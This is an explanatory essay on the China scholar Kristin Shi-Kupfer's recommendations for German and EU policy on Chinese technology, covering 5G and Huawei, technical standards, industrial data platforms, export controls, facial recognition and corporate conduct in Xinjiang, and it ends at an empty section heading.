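# Kristin Shi-Kupfer's recommendations for European and German technology policy toward China

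## Kristin Shi-Kupfer and the European debate on Chinese technology

Kristin Shi-Kupfer is a German China scholar who has advised Germany and the EU on how to deal with Chinese digital technology. She is professor of Sinology at the University of Trier and a senior associate fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank that the private foundation Stiftung Mercator founded in 2013. Her recommendations concern telecommunications networks, technical standards (the agreed specifications that let products work together), data, trade, research cooperation and dialogue on the ethics of artificial intelligence. She made most of them around 2019 and 2020. European governments had long treated China mainly as a market and a partner, but around that time EU officials also began to call it a competitor and a rival.

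### Career

Shi-Kupfer studied Chinese politics and religion and worked as a journalist before she turned to technology. According to her University of Trier staff page, *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, she studied Sinology and political science from 1994 to 2001 in Trier, at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Henan University in Kaifeng. Her doctoral thesis was on spiritual and religious groups in China after 1978. From 2007 to 2011 she reported from Beijing for German-language media, including the Austrian magazine *Profil* and the Protestant news agency epd.

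The authorities began to take social media seriously during Shi-Kupfer's years in Beijing. She described the change in *I Was in Hong Kong During the Night of the Handover*, a 2019 interview with Désirée Meili for Asia Society Switzerland. At first, she said, people posted photographs of pollution or unfair treatment, which turned local grievances into regional ones, and many hoped that this pressure from below would bring change. The government paid little attention until the 2009 protests in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. It then banned Twitter and Facebook, and learned to use social media to spread its own account of events. By 2019 Shi-Kupfer was pointing to facial recognition, and to Xinjiang as the worst example of what an authoritarian state can do with such tools.

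She joined MERICS the year it was founded and headed its research on politics, society and the media until September 2020. She now holds the chair in Trier and the fellowship, and her MERICS profile, *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, still listed both in June 2026. MERICS has about 30 staff, and its only shareholder, Stiftung Mercator, committed 33 million euros to it for 2013 to 2023. The Chinese government sanctioned MERICS in March 2021 in response to EU sanctions on officials in Xinjiang, and lifted its sanctions at least partly in July 2025. Access to China had become difficult well before the sanctions. Shi-Kupfer told Meili in 2019 that some colleagues did not know until the last minute whether they would get a visa, and that a Chinese law on foreign non-governmental organisations had made cooperation riskier for Chinese researchers.

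### The Sino-German expert group

Since 2019 Shi-Kupfer has also been a member of a Sino-German expert group on digital business models. Sources differ on who set it up. MERICS names the German economics and research ministries, while the University of Trier names only the economics ministry, as does *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, a page from Paris IEA, a French research institute where she was a fellow in early 2020. Organisations that took part in the work support the second version. One of them, Fraunhofer IMW, a German research institute with two members in the expert group, reports that the economics ministry and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) jointly initiated the larger working group. MERICS may have confused the group with another of her appointments, since in May 2017 she joined a research ministry expert committee on a German-Chinese innovation platform.

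The larger body goes back to a memorandum of July 2015, in which the two ministries agreed to cooperate on "Industrie 4.0", the German name for the thorough digitalisation of manufacturing. GIZ's *Sino-German Industry 4.0 Cooperation*, a project description by the German government's agency for international cooperation, counts 80 experts from business and academia. They draft recommendations for a yearly meeting of German state secretaries and Chinese vice ministers. In 2019 the experts worked in four groups, on artificial intelligence, training, the industrial internet and digital business models. The last of these is almost certainly Shi-Kupfer's. DQINDIA's *Sino-German Co-operation on Industrie 4.0* (2019) reported that this group's programme consisted of a study of German and Chinese cases, an analysis of what companies need in order to scale up a digital business model, and a plan for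 company workshops. The study was confidential when the experts presented it in Berlin that November. Fraunhofer IMW names its own two researchers as co-authors. There is no record of whether Shi-Kupfer contributed, so the study can't be used as evidence of her views.

It is also unclear whether the group still meets. GIZ's *Shaping the digital transformation of industry on a global scale* lists the supporting project's term as 2016 to 2022. But a sister group on standards held its sixteenth meeting in November 2025 in Qingdao, with officials from both ministries, according to SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China.

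Her seat is relevant to reading her advice because she was writing critically about Chinese technology policy while serving in a forum that two governments had created to promote trade and make industrial cooperation easier.

### Partner, competitor and rival

On 12 March 2019, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published *EU-China*, the paper that gave the European debate its framing phrase. *EU-China* assigned China four simultaneous roles, each in different policy areas: a cooperation partner with closely aligned aims, a negotiating partner with whom the EU must balance interests, an economic competitor for technological leadership, and a "systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". Officials soon merged the first two, and the formula became "partner, competitor and systemic rival". The South China Morning Post noted in *European Union calls for united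 trade and tech front against ‘rival’ China* that the Commission had never before called China a competitor or a rival.

The formula sorts policy areas, placing climate policy under partnership, car exports under competition and human rights under rivalry. Digital technology is hard to sort this way because one Chinese company can be a cheap supplier to a European telecoms operator, a competitor of a European manufacturer and a risk to the state in which both do business. The Commission saw part of this problem. It complained that Chinese industrial policy, above all the "Made in China 2025" programme, protected domestic champions through subsidies, closed procurement markets and rules on where companies must keep data. It also warned that foreign investment, foreign influence on standards and foreign equipment could endanger security, most of all in 5G, the mobile networks that were to connect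 "billions of objects and systems". It promised a common European approach to 5G security.

A supplier's nationality matters, even when its product is good, because the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the state organs it controls, has a hold over Chinese companies. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) pointed out in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* that Chinese companies must by law assist the intelligence services and keep that assistance secret. The German government adds that this duty also applies abroad. Under the policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing develops civilian and military technology together, which blurs the line between a company's interests and the army's. Ownership can blur it further. According to *China's digital platform economy*, a 2020 MERICS report that Shi-Kupfer co-wrote, INDICS, one of the leading Chinese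 platforms for connecting factories, belongs to a state-owned missile manufacturer and received early support from Siemens. MIIT, the Chinese partner in the Industrie 4.0 cooperation, was the ministry steering the growth of such platforms, according to the same report. This does not prove that any particular company has passed on a customer's data or would sabotage a network. The concern is what the party-state could demand in a crisis, which no inspection of the equipment can settle. Buyers of Chinese network technology therefore have to make a political judgement about the Chinese government, which purchasing departments are poorly placed to do.

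### Decoupling, de-risking and autonomy

The EU chose to "de-risk" its relationship with China, which means reducing dependence where it is dangerous and keeping the other ties. Von der Leyen proposed this on 30 March 2023 at an event that MERICS co-hosted in Brussels, where she called decoupling, or cutting economic and technological ties broadly, neither viable nor in Europe's interest. She argued that most trade in goods and services is mutually beneficial and carries little risk. But Europe bought 98 per cent of its rare earths, 93 per cent of its magnesium and 97 per cent of its lithium from China. She wanted to keep diplomatic channels to Beijing open. Her economic proposals were to strengthen European industry, use existing trade instruments more boldly, create new tools for a few sensitive technologies, and work more closely with other countries.

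In practice, decoupling requires anyone who wants to keep a tie with China to justify it, while de-risking requires a justification from whoever wants to cut one. The weak point is the word "dangerous", which can be read broadly. Von der Leyen named microelectronics, quantum computing, robotics, artificial intelligence and biotechnology as examples of sensitive fields, and a government that restricted all of these would be partway to decoupling in high technology. Table.Media's *Von der Leyen shows clear lines toward Beijing* (2023) observed that she left out the usual formula of partner, competitor and rival.

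De-risking serves an older EU aim, "open strategic autonomy", which means staying open to trade without letting dependence on others limit Europe's freedom to act. Openness and autonomy conflict, and much of the dispute over Chinese technology is about how much. Banning a supplier increases autonomy but reduces openness, and it usually makes equipment more expensive.

Shi-Kupfer had sketched a similar middle course more than three years before the speech, though for European think tanks rather than for trade. She told Meili that both parties in Washington had come to agree that it was time to disengage from China, and that such confrontation was "not very European". She did not want to play down what was happening in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. She said Europeans should set red lines and state them more clearly to Chinese officials, while looking for meaningful ways to stay in contact. This is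 more an attitude than a policy, and it leaves open where the lines run for a network operator or a university laboratory.

### Germany's 2023 strategy

Germany set some of those lines on 13 July 2023, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz's cabinet approved the country's first China strategy, a 64-page document (Associated Press, 2023). Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock presented it at MERICS, according to *Germany’s strategy towards China* (2023), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW. In its *Strategy on China* (2023), the German Federal Government adopted the EU's description of China as a partner, competitor and systemic rival, said that rivalry and competition had grown in recent years, and committed itself to de-risking while ruling out decoupling.

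On infrastructure, the government relied on a law that requires operators to report the first planned use of a critical component and allows the state to forbid it. This procedure already covered public 5G networks. The government wanted to extend the list of critical functions to energy and promised a swift review of whether the rules worked. It also announced that it would restrict Chinese apps on official devices because Chinese authorities might gain access to the data.

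Its policy on standards was more cooperative than the language of rivalry suggests. The government wanted more Germans and Europeans in the international bodies that write technical standards, but it also wanted to keep China involved so that it would not retreat into its own national standards. On research, the government said that military-civil fusion limits cooperation and that even basic research can have military value in Chinese planning. It planned to deny public money to projects likely to drain knowledge to China, or to attach conditions, and wanted state funding to favour common problems such as climate change. Export controls require sellers to get permission before selling certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The government promised to review the control lists with attention to cybersecurity and surveillance technology, partly to prevent repression in China.

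The cabinet hoped to do all this "at no additional cost to the overall federal budget". That is a serious limit, because replacing network equipment, training staff for standards bodies and checking research partners all cost money, which companies and universities must pay if the state does not.

Nadine Godehardt (2024) makes a deeper criticism in *The Logic of Germany's China Policy in the Zeitenwende*, a study for the Berlin institute SWP. She argues that the strategy is really about Germany, because it protects the country as a place to do business and sets no long-term goal for relations with China. She considers the formula of partner, competitor and rival out of date because it describes what China is to Germany but not where German policy should lead. In *Germany's new China strategy*, Bernhard Bartsch and Claudia Wessling (2023) of MERICS judged that Germany was still struggling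 to balance business against politics. Godehardt's objection is harder to answer with better policy instruments, because a government can screen, review and restrict for years without deciding what relationship it wants with China. In January 2025, the German Federal Foreign Office's *The 2023 Federal Government Strategy on China* (2025) still presented the strategy as the government's compass.

### What she has written

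Shi-Kupfer's contribution to this debate is small, consisting of a few policy papers, a 2020 statement to the German parliament, and some interviews and essays. The most detailed advice is in two joint papers for MERICS, a 2019 study of China's digital rise with Mareike Ohlberg and a 2020 report on industrial platforms with Rebecca Arcesati and others. She and Yishu Mao also wrote an academic article on Chinese debates about AI ethics. The pieces for which the University of Trier lists her as sole author are about Chinese society and media: how the party manages relations with the population, who shapes opinion online, and why young Chinese people opt out of the race for success. She put her name to the recommendations in the joint papers, but they are weaker evidence of her personal view than an interview or a statement of her own.

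Nearly all of this work predates 2023. The main papers were three or four years old when von der Leyen gave her speech and the German cabinet adopted its strategy. Their advice was written for a time when European governments were still deciding whether to let Huawei build their 5G networks. Where that advice resembles later policy, the resemblance alone does not show influence, since the Commission had set out many of the same concerns in March 2019.

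## The 2019 and 2020 studies on digital infrastructure, standards and industrial data

*China's Digital Rise* (Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg 2019) contains Shi-Kupfer's fullest advice to Europe. It began as a foresight paper on China's digital policy, which the European Political Strategy Centre, then the European Commission's in-house think tank, commissioned in autumn 2018. At least part of the Commission therefore wanted this analysis before the Commission called China a rival in March 2019. MERICS published the resulting study in April 2019, although the University of Trier lists it under 2020. On 5G, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg urged governments to use the Commission's own recommendations as their blueprint.

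### A digital strategy run from the top

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg argue that the commercial expansion of Chinese technology companies can't be separated from the aims of the party-state. Beijing expects digital technology to bring new sources of growth, tighter control over companies and citizens, and more power abroad. It shielded Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent from foreign competitors at home while letting them raise money on foreign stock markets. To steer companies, the party sets up committees inside them, and the government grants licences, cheap loans and privileged access to public contracts. Sometimes the state also buys "special management shares", which amount to one or two per cent of a listed company.

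China's state-owned enterprises and planning commission tend to favour self-reliance, while newer industries want foreign capital and markets. Ministries are reluctant to share data with each other. Much investment is wasted, and the authors thought that growing party control might slow innovation. China also depended on foreign chips. In 2018 a temporary American export ban forced ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, to halt major operations. The advice to Europe rests on China being both strong enough to pose a risk and dependent enough for Europe to bargain with it.

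### The evidence on 5G, AI and quantum technology

The 5G figures are the most relevant to Europe. China had 14.1 network sites per 10,000 people, compared with 8.7 in Germany and 4.7 in the United States, and planned to spend $411 billion on 5G between 2020 and 2030. Chinese experts had submitted 40 per cent of the standards and 32 per cent of the documents in 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks. 3GPP is a partnership of regional telecoms bodies, though Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrongly describe it as part of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Counting submissions measures effort better than influence, since a proposal can be trivial or fail.

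Huawei had equipped 51 of 180 5G trials in Europe, more than any other manufacturer, while Ericsson and Nokia together had equipped 80. The authors write that many EU countries were vulnerable to dependence because they lacked "price-competitive" European or American alternatives. Their count suggests that European alternatives existed and that the problem was mainly their price.

They report that China filed 30,000 artificial intelligence patents in 2018, two and a half times the American number. The city of Tianjin alone announced a fund of 13.5 billion euros, nine times the French national fund. But China had only about 39,000 AI researchers, fewer than half as many as the United States, and bought its chips abroad. The authors concede that such counts have limits, and they cite Chinese experts who feared an "AI bubble".

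Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg make a weaker case on quantum technology. They write that China had spent at least ten times as much on quantum research as the United States, with estimates starting at 50 billion dollars, but the source appears to be a 2016 blog post. The sums they itemise are far smaller, at about 220 million euros from the central government and a fund of nearly 1.6 billion dollars in Anhui province. Their evidence on results is better. In September 2017 researchers held a video call between Beijing and Vienna using quantum encryption, which encodes information in particles of light so that eavesdropping leaves a trace. China also led the world in patents on quantum encryption, though it ranked only fifth in quantum computing. Its breakthroughs had relied on foreign researchers, mostly in Europe. This reliance gave Europe some bargaining power, but it also meant that European laboratories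 were helping a programme that the Chinese military partly funded.

### How standards turn into power

When a standards body adopts a company's technology, every manufacturer that wants to sell compatible equipment has to use it. The company can charge them licence fees if it holds the patents. It also has working products while competitors are still redesigning theirs, and this early lead tends to last because customers buy equipment that works with what they already own.

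Chinese experts blame American dominance of internet standards for holding back their country's IT industry. In 2011 China failed to win a majority in ISO for its own alternative to Wi-Fi, but by 2018 it had persuaded ISO's members to approve its reference architecture for the "internet of things" (connected devices and machines). A Chinese official also headed the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. Yet China's position was uneven, according to the paper's figures. It ran 64 of 249 committee secretariats in ISO but only 9 of 82 in the International Electrotechnical Commission, and it chaired one of the telecoms agency's eleven study groups.

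The political effect is harder to measure. The design of a city's camera network or payment system determines which data it collects and who can read them, and a government that buys the system accepts those choices. Huawei had signed agreements on "smart city" systems with Duisburg, Malta and Serbia's interior ministry, among others. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg criticize European governments for asking very few questions about the long-term risks. They point out that such systems in China serve both public administration and surveillance. Chinese companies can also spread their country's specifications by building infrastructure abroad, without winning a vote in a standards committee.

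Given this analysis, the 2019 paper's advice on standards bodies has surprisingly little detail. The paper recommends that Europe harmonise its own digital standards, work with like-minded countries on cybersecurity standards, and coordinate with China on selected ones. It doesn't explain how Europe should staff and finance its work in international committees, or how it should vote there. The 2020 platform report is more practical. It advises Germany to invest in research that precedes standards, support industry-led standardisation, and train specialists who can influence decisions in international bodies.

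### The advice to Europe

The 2019 study ends with sixteen recommendations, which overlap. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What Europe should do | Who should act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Digital industry | Build an autonomous digital policy and prepare for American pressure | The EU and its members, through new financing, joint research and common laws |
| 5G and other critical infrastructure | Assess risks jointly, reduce dependence and share information about Chinese suppliers | Governments and the Commission, through its digital department, the EU intelligence centre and the cybersecurity agency ENISA |
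| Cyberattacks | Agree on sanctions and apply international law to states' conduct online | The EU, building on ENISA's permanent mandate |
| Market access | Make Chinese investors' access conditional, and press China on data flows and e-commerce | Regulators, and negotiators in trade and investment talks |
| Exports and research | Close gaps in export controls on surveillance technology, monitor research with military uses, and set red lines and exit options for joint projects | No body named |
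| Knowledge of China | Track weaknesses and disagreements in Chinese plans and expert debates | A new Europe-China task force that coordinates policy and commissions short studies |
| Privacy and ethics | Object when Chinese rules infringe Europeans' privacy, and promote EU data protection law abroad | No body named |
| Cooperation with China | Coordinate on selected standards and industrial AI, on EU terms | No body named |
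| Other countries | Oppose Chinese subsidies together and offer alternatives to China's "Digital Silk Road" | The EU with the United States and its intelligence allies, South Korea and Japan, and through its own Connectivity Strategy |

The list of recommendations is not ranked and includes no costs. The authors want Europe to move closer to Washington on China, but also to prepare for American pressure and avoid dependence on American technology. They favour Washington because Europe shares democratic institutions with the United States, but they don't explain what a government should do when American demands conflict with European interests.

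China's Cyber Security Law of 2017 requires companies to store personal and "important" data in China, and it authorises security reviews that can expose a product's source code. Chinese data protection rules draw heavily on the EU's but barely restrict the state's own use of data, and China has no independent courts to enforce a data transfer agreement against the Communist Party. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg therefore advise caution about any such agreement between the EU and China. They also want Europe to watch for forced transfers by Chinese digital service companies and to agree on safe data flows with like-minded countries. They don't explain how a European regulator would detect a forced transfer that Chinese law requires the company to keep secret.

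They saw room for cooperation where each side had something the other lacked. Chinese companies were good at digital business models and integrated applications, while European ones led in smart manufacturing and high-quality components. They also saw the security risks of cheap household devices as a reason to work with China. In 2016 and 2017 attackers used large numbers of poorly secured devices, including Chinese cameras and video recorders, to flood websites with traffic. They proposed extending EU-China work on standards to such devices, with production and safety checks.

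### Industrial data and German companies

*Chinas digitale Plattformökonomie* (Arcesati, Holzmann and colleagues, 2020) examines one of these fields in detail. Shi-Kupfer is one of seven authors, listed alphabetically, so her share of the work is unknown. The German economics ministry supported both the project and her expert group on digital business models. The team used Chinese sources up to December 2019 and interviewed 25 experts.

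An industrial platform collects data from machines in many factories and analyzes it, for example to predict when a part will fail. The predictions improve as more machines supply data. A machine maker can use this data to improve its products and sell maintenance. If the platform's operator keeps the data to itself, it may take that business.

Gaps in Chinese technology created opportunities for German companies. China imported nearly 80 per cent of its advanced sensors, up to 90 per cent of its chips and 95 per cent of its high-end industrial controllers. Foreign companies supplied more than 90 per cent of its advanced industrial software. China had not begun work on 63 per cent of the 324 standards it planned for the industrial internet, which left foreigners some room to contribute. Siemens and Bosch had already arranged to run their platforms in China on the clouds of Alibaba and Huawei.

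These deals did not mean that the market was open. The authors attribute them largely to China's technological needs and found that foreign companies mostly supplied components or supplementary services. In the first half of 2018, Alibaba held 43 per cent of the Chinese market for basic public cloud services, while Amazon, the strongest foreign provider, held 6.9 per cent. Foreign companies had been able to join the national committee on information security standards since 2016, but the committee moved some of its work to a group without foreign members.

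Arcesati and colleagues considered cybersecurity and data rules the greatest risk. China ranks IT systems by how much harm their failure could cause, and industrial platforms would probably fall into a class that requires complex monitoring, testing and certification. Foreign companies might have to reveal source code and other sensitive intellectual property during these checks. The rules on data exports were unclear. A 2017 guideline listed many kinds of industrial data as closely linked to national security, but a May 2019 draft excluded companies' business and production data from the "important data" category. If Beijing made the older approach binding, German companies could lose access to industrial data on Chinese platforms.

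The authors also warned German companies that their reputations could suffer if their products helped to develop Chinese weapons or surveillance technology. The Chinese army already used CASICloud, which operated the INDICS platform that Siemens had helped to develop, to manage purchases of weapons and equipment.

The report recommends conditional cooperation. Germany should use China's dependence to demand clearer rules and equal market access, and consider attaching conditions to the supply of components that China cannot replace. It should also protect intellectual property, set consistent rules for joint research, and host more joint projects. But this bargaining power shrinks as China develops its own components, and using it gives Beijing a reason to develop them faster. According to the 2019 study, the American ban on ZTE had this effect because it revived the Chinese debate about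 self-reliance. A threat to withhold components might therefore win one concession but lose the market afterwards. The advice was time-limited, although the report set no deadline.

### The case for limiting Huawei

Neither study calls for a ban on Huawei. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg set out the main argument for limits in 2019. They wrote that European intelligence agencies worried less about "smoking guns" than about the difficulty of detecting or ruling out illegitimate data flows. Huawei cited legal opinions that Chinese law does not oblige it to help the country's intelligence services, but many experts replied that it would find it hard to refuse. Shi-Kupfer discussed Chinese-built infrastructure again in her 2020 statement to the German parliament.

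A 5G supplier's legal and political environment is a legitimate part of the risk, because the supplier also provides software updates, repairs and spare parts for years. A clean inspection today can't show what Huawei will do after an order from Beijing. Britain had tried inspection more seriously than most countries, with a special centre for examining Huawei's products, and in 2018 the centre's oversight board could no longer give full assurance. Critics of a ban point out that nobody has publicly proved there is a deliberate Chinese backdoor in Europe's 5G networks. This is a strong objection to the claim that Huawei has already built one, but it doesn't address what the company might do later.

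However, the argument shows only that Beijing could exert pressure, not how likely it is to do so. It also applies to every connected Chinese product and, in a weaker form, to American suppliers, so governments still have to decide which equipment matters most. The core of a mobile network is an obvious place to start because it identifies users and directs traffic. Base stations, which connect phones to the network, are far more numerous and costly to replace. An attacker who controlled them would have less access to data but could still disrupt the network.

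Cost is the operators' main objection. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) quotes an executive of the Austrian operator Magenta Telekom, who cited an industry estimate of up to 40 billion euros for Europe. Even if the EU bore the whole cost, that would be about 90 euros per resident, spread over several years. Magenta's competitor Drei expected to pay several hundred million euros and warned of considerable effects on customers. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, and the operators' association that produced the estimate both have an interest in a high figure. Still, Drei alone would have to change equipment at several thousand sites.

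Both companies want objective technical criteria and realistic transition periods. The transition periods are reasonable, but technical criteria don't address the political risk. Cost is a good reason to replace equipment gradually, starting with the core, but not to keep buying it, since each new purchase adds to the later cost of replacement. As early as 2019, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg cited analysts who thought Europe had begun the debate too late.

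### What Germany and the EU have decided

In January 2020, EU member states and the Commission agreed on a "toolbox" for 5G security, which recommended restricting high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts of the network but left the decisions to national governments. In June 2023, the Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. This was close to the joint risk assessment recommended in the 2019 study, but member states had no common obligation to act on it.

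Germany acted late and cautiously. In July 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland agreed with the interior ministry to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They must also replace Huawei's and ZTE's critical management software in the access and transport networks by the end of 2029. Chinese antennas and base stations could otherwise stay. The compromise protected the most sensitive functions and spared the operators most of the cost, but it left them dependent on Chinese equipment in the largest part of the network.

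By November 2026 Berlin was reconsidering that part too. Semlali (2026) reports in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt, that the Federal Network Agency was considering classifying 5G base stations as especially sensitive for the first time, though no decision had been made. This could shut Huawei and ZTE out of the German market for base stations. Because the systems are tightly integrated, operators can't always replace single parts with another manufacturer's. The interior ministry also wanted to keep critical components from suppliers it distrusts out of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. That would be cheaper than removing them later.

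The EU's revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would make restrictions on Chinese equipment binding across the bloc, was also still a proposal in mid-November, Xinhua reported. China's commerce ministry objected that Europe was stretching the concept of national security. Telecoms executives opposed the plan in September, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). In November Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to resist it, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*.

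National policies are diverging. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) describes Germany and Spain as the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers. Germany was preparing to push Huawei out, while Spain had decided to keep it in its mobile networks. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg warned of such a "digital split" in 2019.

The debate has also spread beyond mobile phones. In June 2026 a maintenance error disabled the German railway's radio network and stopped trains across the country. Experts then called for the rapid removal of Chinese network technology, according to WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026). The failure showed how much damage the loss of one network can do, although a maintenance error is not evidence of sabotage. The same month, in answer to a question from the Green parliamentary group, the German government disclosed that it had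 no comprehensive picture of where critical infrastructure contained Chinese components, as *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* (2026) reported. Without one, Berlin cannot reliably estimate the cost of replacement or give its EU partners the information that the 2019 study recommended governments share.

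## The 2020 statement to the German parliament and the conditions on trade and research

Shi-Kupfer took a harder line on Chinese infrastructure in her 2020 statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, than in the two joint studies. She wrote the statement, *Menschenrechte und politische Teilhabe im digitalen Zeitalter*, for the human rights committee's public hearing on digital technology on 17 June 2020, for which she answered questions from the parliamentary groups. Its eight pages are mostly bullet points, so many of her reasons are only one sentence long. She submitted it as a MERICS researcher but is its only author.

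Shi-Kupfer started from the Chinese government's claim that digital surveillance is an efficient way to restore security and order. The government cited its handling of Covid-19 as proof. It also argued that each country may adapt human rights to its own circumstances, and that collective rights such as security and economic development rank above individual freedom. Shi-Kupfer expected this argument to gain support abroad the more foreigners praised China's digital response to the pandemic. She also warned that exports of Chinese apps, data storage and networks could expose the personal data of people who are not Chinese citizens.

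### Infrastructure, transparency and procurement

Shi-Kupfer wrote that it was "not appropriate" for Chinese companies to build or expand digital infrastructure in Europe. She mentioned technical risks, but her main reason was the politicised legal environment in which these companies operate. The 2019 study had drawn a milder conclusion from the same argument. Her stricter conclusion is one sentence in a long list, and it doesn't define digital infrastructure or address Chinese equipment already installed.

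She also wanted rules that would bind authoritarian states to terms of use in the international digital sphere, including transparency, with sanctions where necessary. She explained that China's party-state largely exempts itself from such duties, although local authorities are a repeated source of data leaks. Such rules would be difficult to enforce, because a European regulator can fine a company that does business in Europe but not a ministry in Beijing. Shi-Kupfer didn't say what states would have to disclose or who would check it.

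Her proposal on procurement is easier to apply, because a state needs less justification to choose its own suppliers than to forbid others from using theirs. Governments, companies and experts would draw up a checklist for judging whether a Chinese company takes part, directly or covertly, in human rights abuses. Public buyers would use it to avoid spending taxpayers' money on technology and companies that profit from grave abuses.

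Shi-Kupfer proposed that a central body, ideally a European one, document Chinese abuses in the international digital sphere. She thought many cases stayed hidden because the Chinese side had promised or granted advantages to foreigners who kept quiet, so she recommended anonymity and protection for witnesses. She also wanted companies to report Chinese attempts to influence their events and advertising, and to stop publishing emotional apologies, which in her view only invite more threats.

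She presented Taiwan as a highly developed digital society whose government protects human rights, and called for closer cooperation with it. Taiwan serves in her argument as a counterexample to Beijing's claim that effective digital government comes from one-party rule. She also proposed refuge programmes for persecuted activists and support for bilingual platforms run by Chinese journalists in Europe.

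### Export controls and facial recognition

The Social Democrats asked whether exports of surveillance software needed further rules. Shi-Kupfer answered that many components can contribute to surveillance in China, so Germany should control both hardware and software more strictly according to their possible uses. This is harder than controlling a fixed list of products, because an ordinary image sensor can go into a factory robot or a police camera, and the licensing official has to judge what the buyer will do with it.

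She wanted the stricter controls to cover Hong Kong, where Beijing was then planning a national security law. She also suggested giving people in Hong Kong and Taiwan technology and training to detect cyberattacks and disinformation. These proposals can conflict in Hong Kong, because software that detects network intruders can also help police find activists. Officials would have to license exports customer by customer, and even then a newspaper that receives the software may not be able to keep it from the authorities.

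The usual objection to export controls is that someone else will supply the goods. China has also worked to replace foreign suppliers. *Forschungsnation China*, Laha's paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, reports that the Chinese education ministry announced about 30 research projects in 2019 on technologies that China could not produce itself if America or Europe stopped exporting them. Shi-Kupfer didn't discuss this problem. Joint European controls would keep German companies from losing orders to French ones, but they wouldn't stop China from developing its own substitutes.

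The controls cannot stop surveillance in Xinjiang once the police can buy an equivalent product elsewhere, but they can still keep German companies from taking part. Several of Shi-Kupfer's proposals fit this second purpose better. Chinese companies had improved their facial recognition systems during the pandemic so that they could identify people in masks and take their temperature, and she wanted someone to check whether these systems contained German or European parts. She also wanted to ensure that technology supplied through German projects in Africa and the Middle East, or through joint projects with China, did not help authoritarian states there build up surveillance.

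The Greens asked a separate question about facial recognition. Shi-Kupfer reported that Chinese authorities used it on a large scale, often without telling people how to object, and that security forces in Xinjiang used it indiscriminately in the name of preventing crime. China had begun to export the technology, including to Europe, and was trying to shape international standards for it. She called for federal rules covering every industry, and for companies to examine their own components and make commitments. The Greens had also asked what European and international regulation might look like, but she said little about this.

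### A camera system for a German city

Suppose a German city wants to install cameras around its main station to compare passers-by with a police list of wanted people, and the cheapest bid comes from a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer would install the cameras, run the recognition software and supply updates for ten years. Such a system is digital infrastructure in any ordinary sense, so under Shi-Kupfer's proposals the city should turn the bid down even if it hasn't found a security flaw.

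The answer is less clear if the city buys only the cameras and runs European software on its own servers. To apply the checklist, the city would have to find out whether the manufacturer also equips the police in Xinjiang and, if so, how much it earns there. A municipal purchasing office can't do that research, but it could look the company up in the central European record, if one existed. If the record listed large sales to the Xinjiang police, the city should refuse to buy. If it listed none, the company might be blameless or might have hidden its business well. The case of a German supplier whose cameras contain Chinese chips and software is also unclear, because the statement doesn't say how far down the supply chain a buyer must look. Nor does it say whether a bad result would give the city the legal right to exclude a bidder.

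If a French company supplied the same product instead of the Chinese one, Shi-Kupfer's objections to the supplier would disappear, but the cameras would still scan the face of everyone who walks to a train. Her statement sets no limit on that beyond its general call for federal rules. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searches for missing people or suspects in serious crimes. The city might therefore have to give up its plan whoever makes the cameras. In any case, it should decide whether it wants to use facial recognition before choosing a supplier.

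### Trade, values and Volkswagen

A year later Shi-Kupfer applied similar reasoning to German companies in China in an interview with Felix Lee, *Trade and values are not mutually exclusive* (5 July 2021). She rejected the idea that Germany was too dependent on China to base its policy on clear principles. She said that mainly individual sectors and companies profited from the trade, and that Chancellor Angela Merkel's caution neither convinced Beijing nor served Germany. The full English text, in *Shi-Kupfer interview + Weak emissions trading*, is Table.Media's own translation.

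Shi-Kupfer mainly argued that companies need the rule of law as much as dissidents do, because reliable rules let companies plan. New Chinese laws on data security and on countering foreign sanctions had extended Beijing's reach to companies abroad, with increasingly unpredictable results. Her argument is convincing but incomplete, because a company can also get certainty from good relations with officials, which gives it a reason to stay quiet about other people's rights.

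When Lee asked about Volkswagen's plant in Urumqi, Shi-Kupfer said it was more than questionable for companies to claim that they didn't know what was happening there or that they checked everything. She said independent monitoring could not be guaranteed in Xinjiang. An audit depends on workers who can speak freely, so a clean report is weak evidence where they can't. She thought companies should reflect on their role in the region and act accordingly, but she did not tell Volkswagen to leave.

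Investors raised the same doubt two years later, questioning the independence of Volkswagen's planned audit (Reuters, *Volkswagen faces fresh investor doubts on independence of planned Xinjiang audit*, 2023). Volkswagen replied that an audit would provide valuable insight (Reuters, *Volkswagen convinced Xinjiang audit will provide insight on human rights situation*, 2023). It sold the plant in November 2024, citing economic reasons. If Shi-Kupfer was right about monitoring, her own procurement checklist has the same weakness. It would have to rely on evidence from outside the factories, such as the satellite images, leaked files and published Chinese documents that she described to Lee as reliable.

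Shi-Kupfer supported EU sanctions against individual officials responsible for abuses in Xinjiang. Such sanctions send a clear signal without accusing a whole country, which makes it harder for Beijing to stir up nationalism. She advised critics to cite Chinese documents and the UN conventions that China has ratified.

### De-risking in 2026

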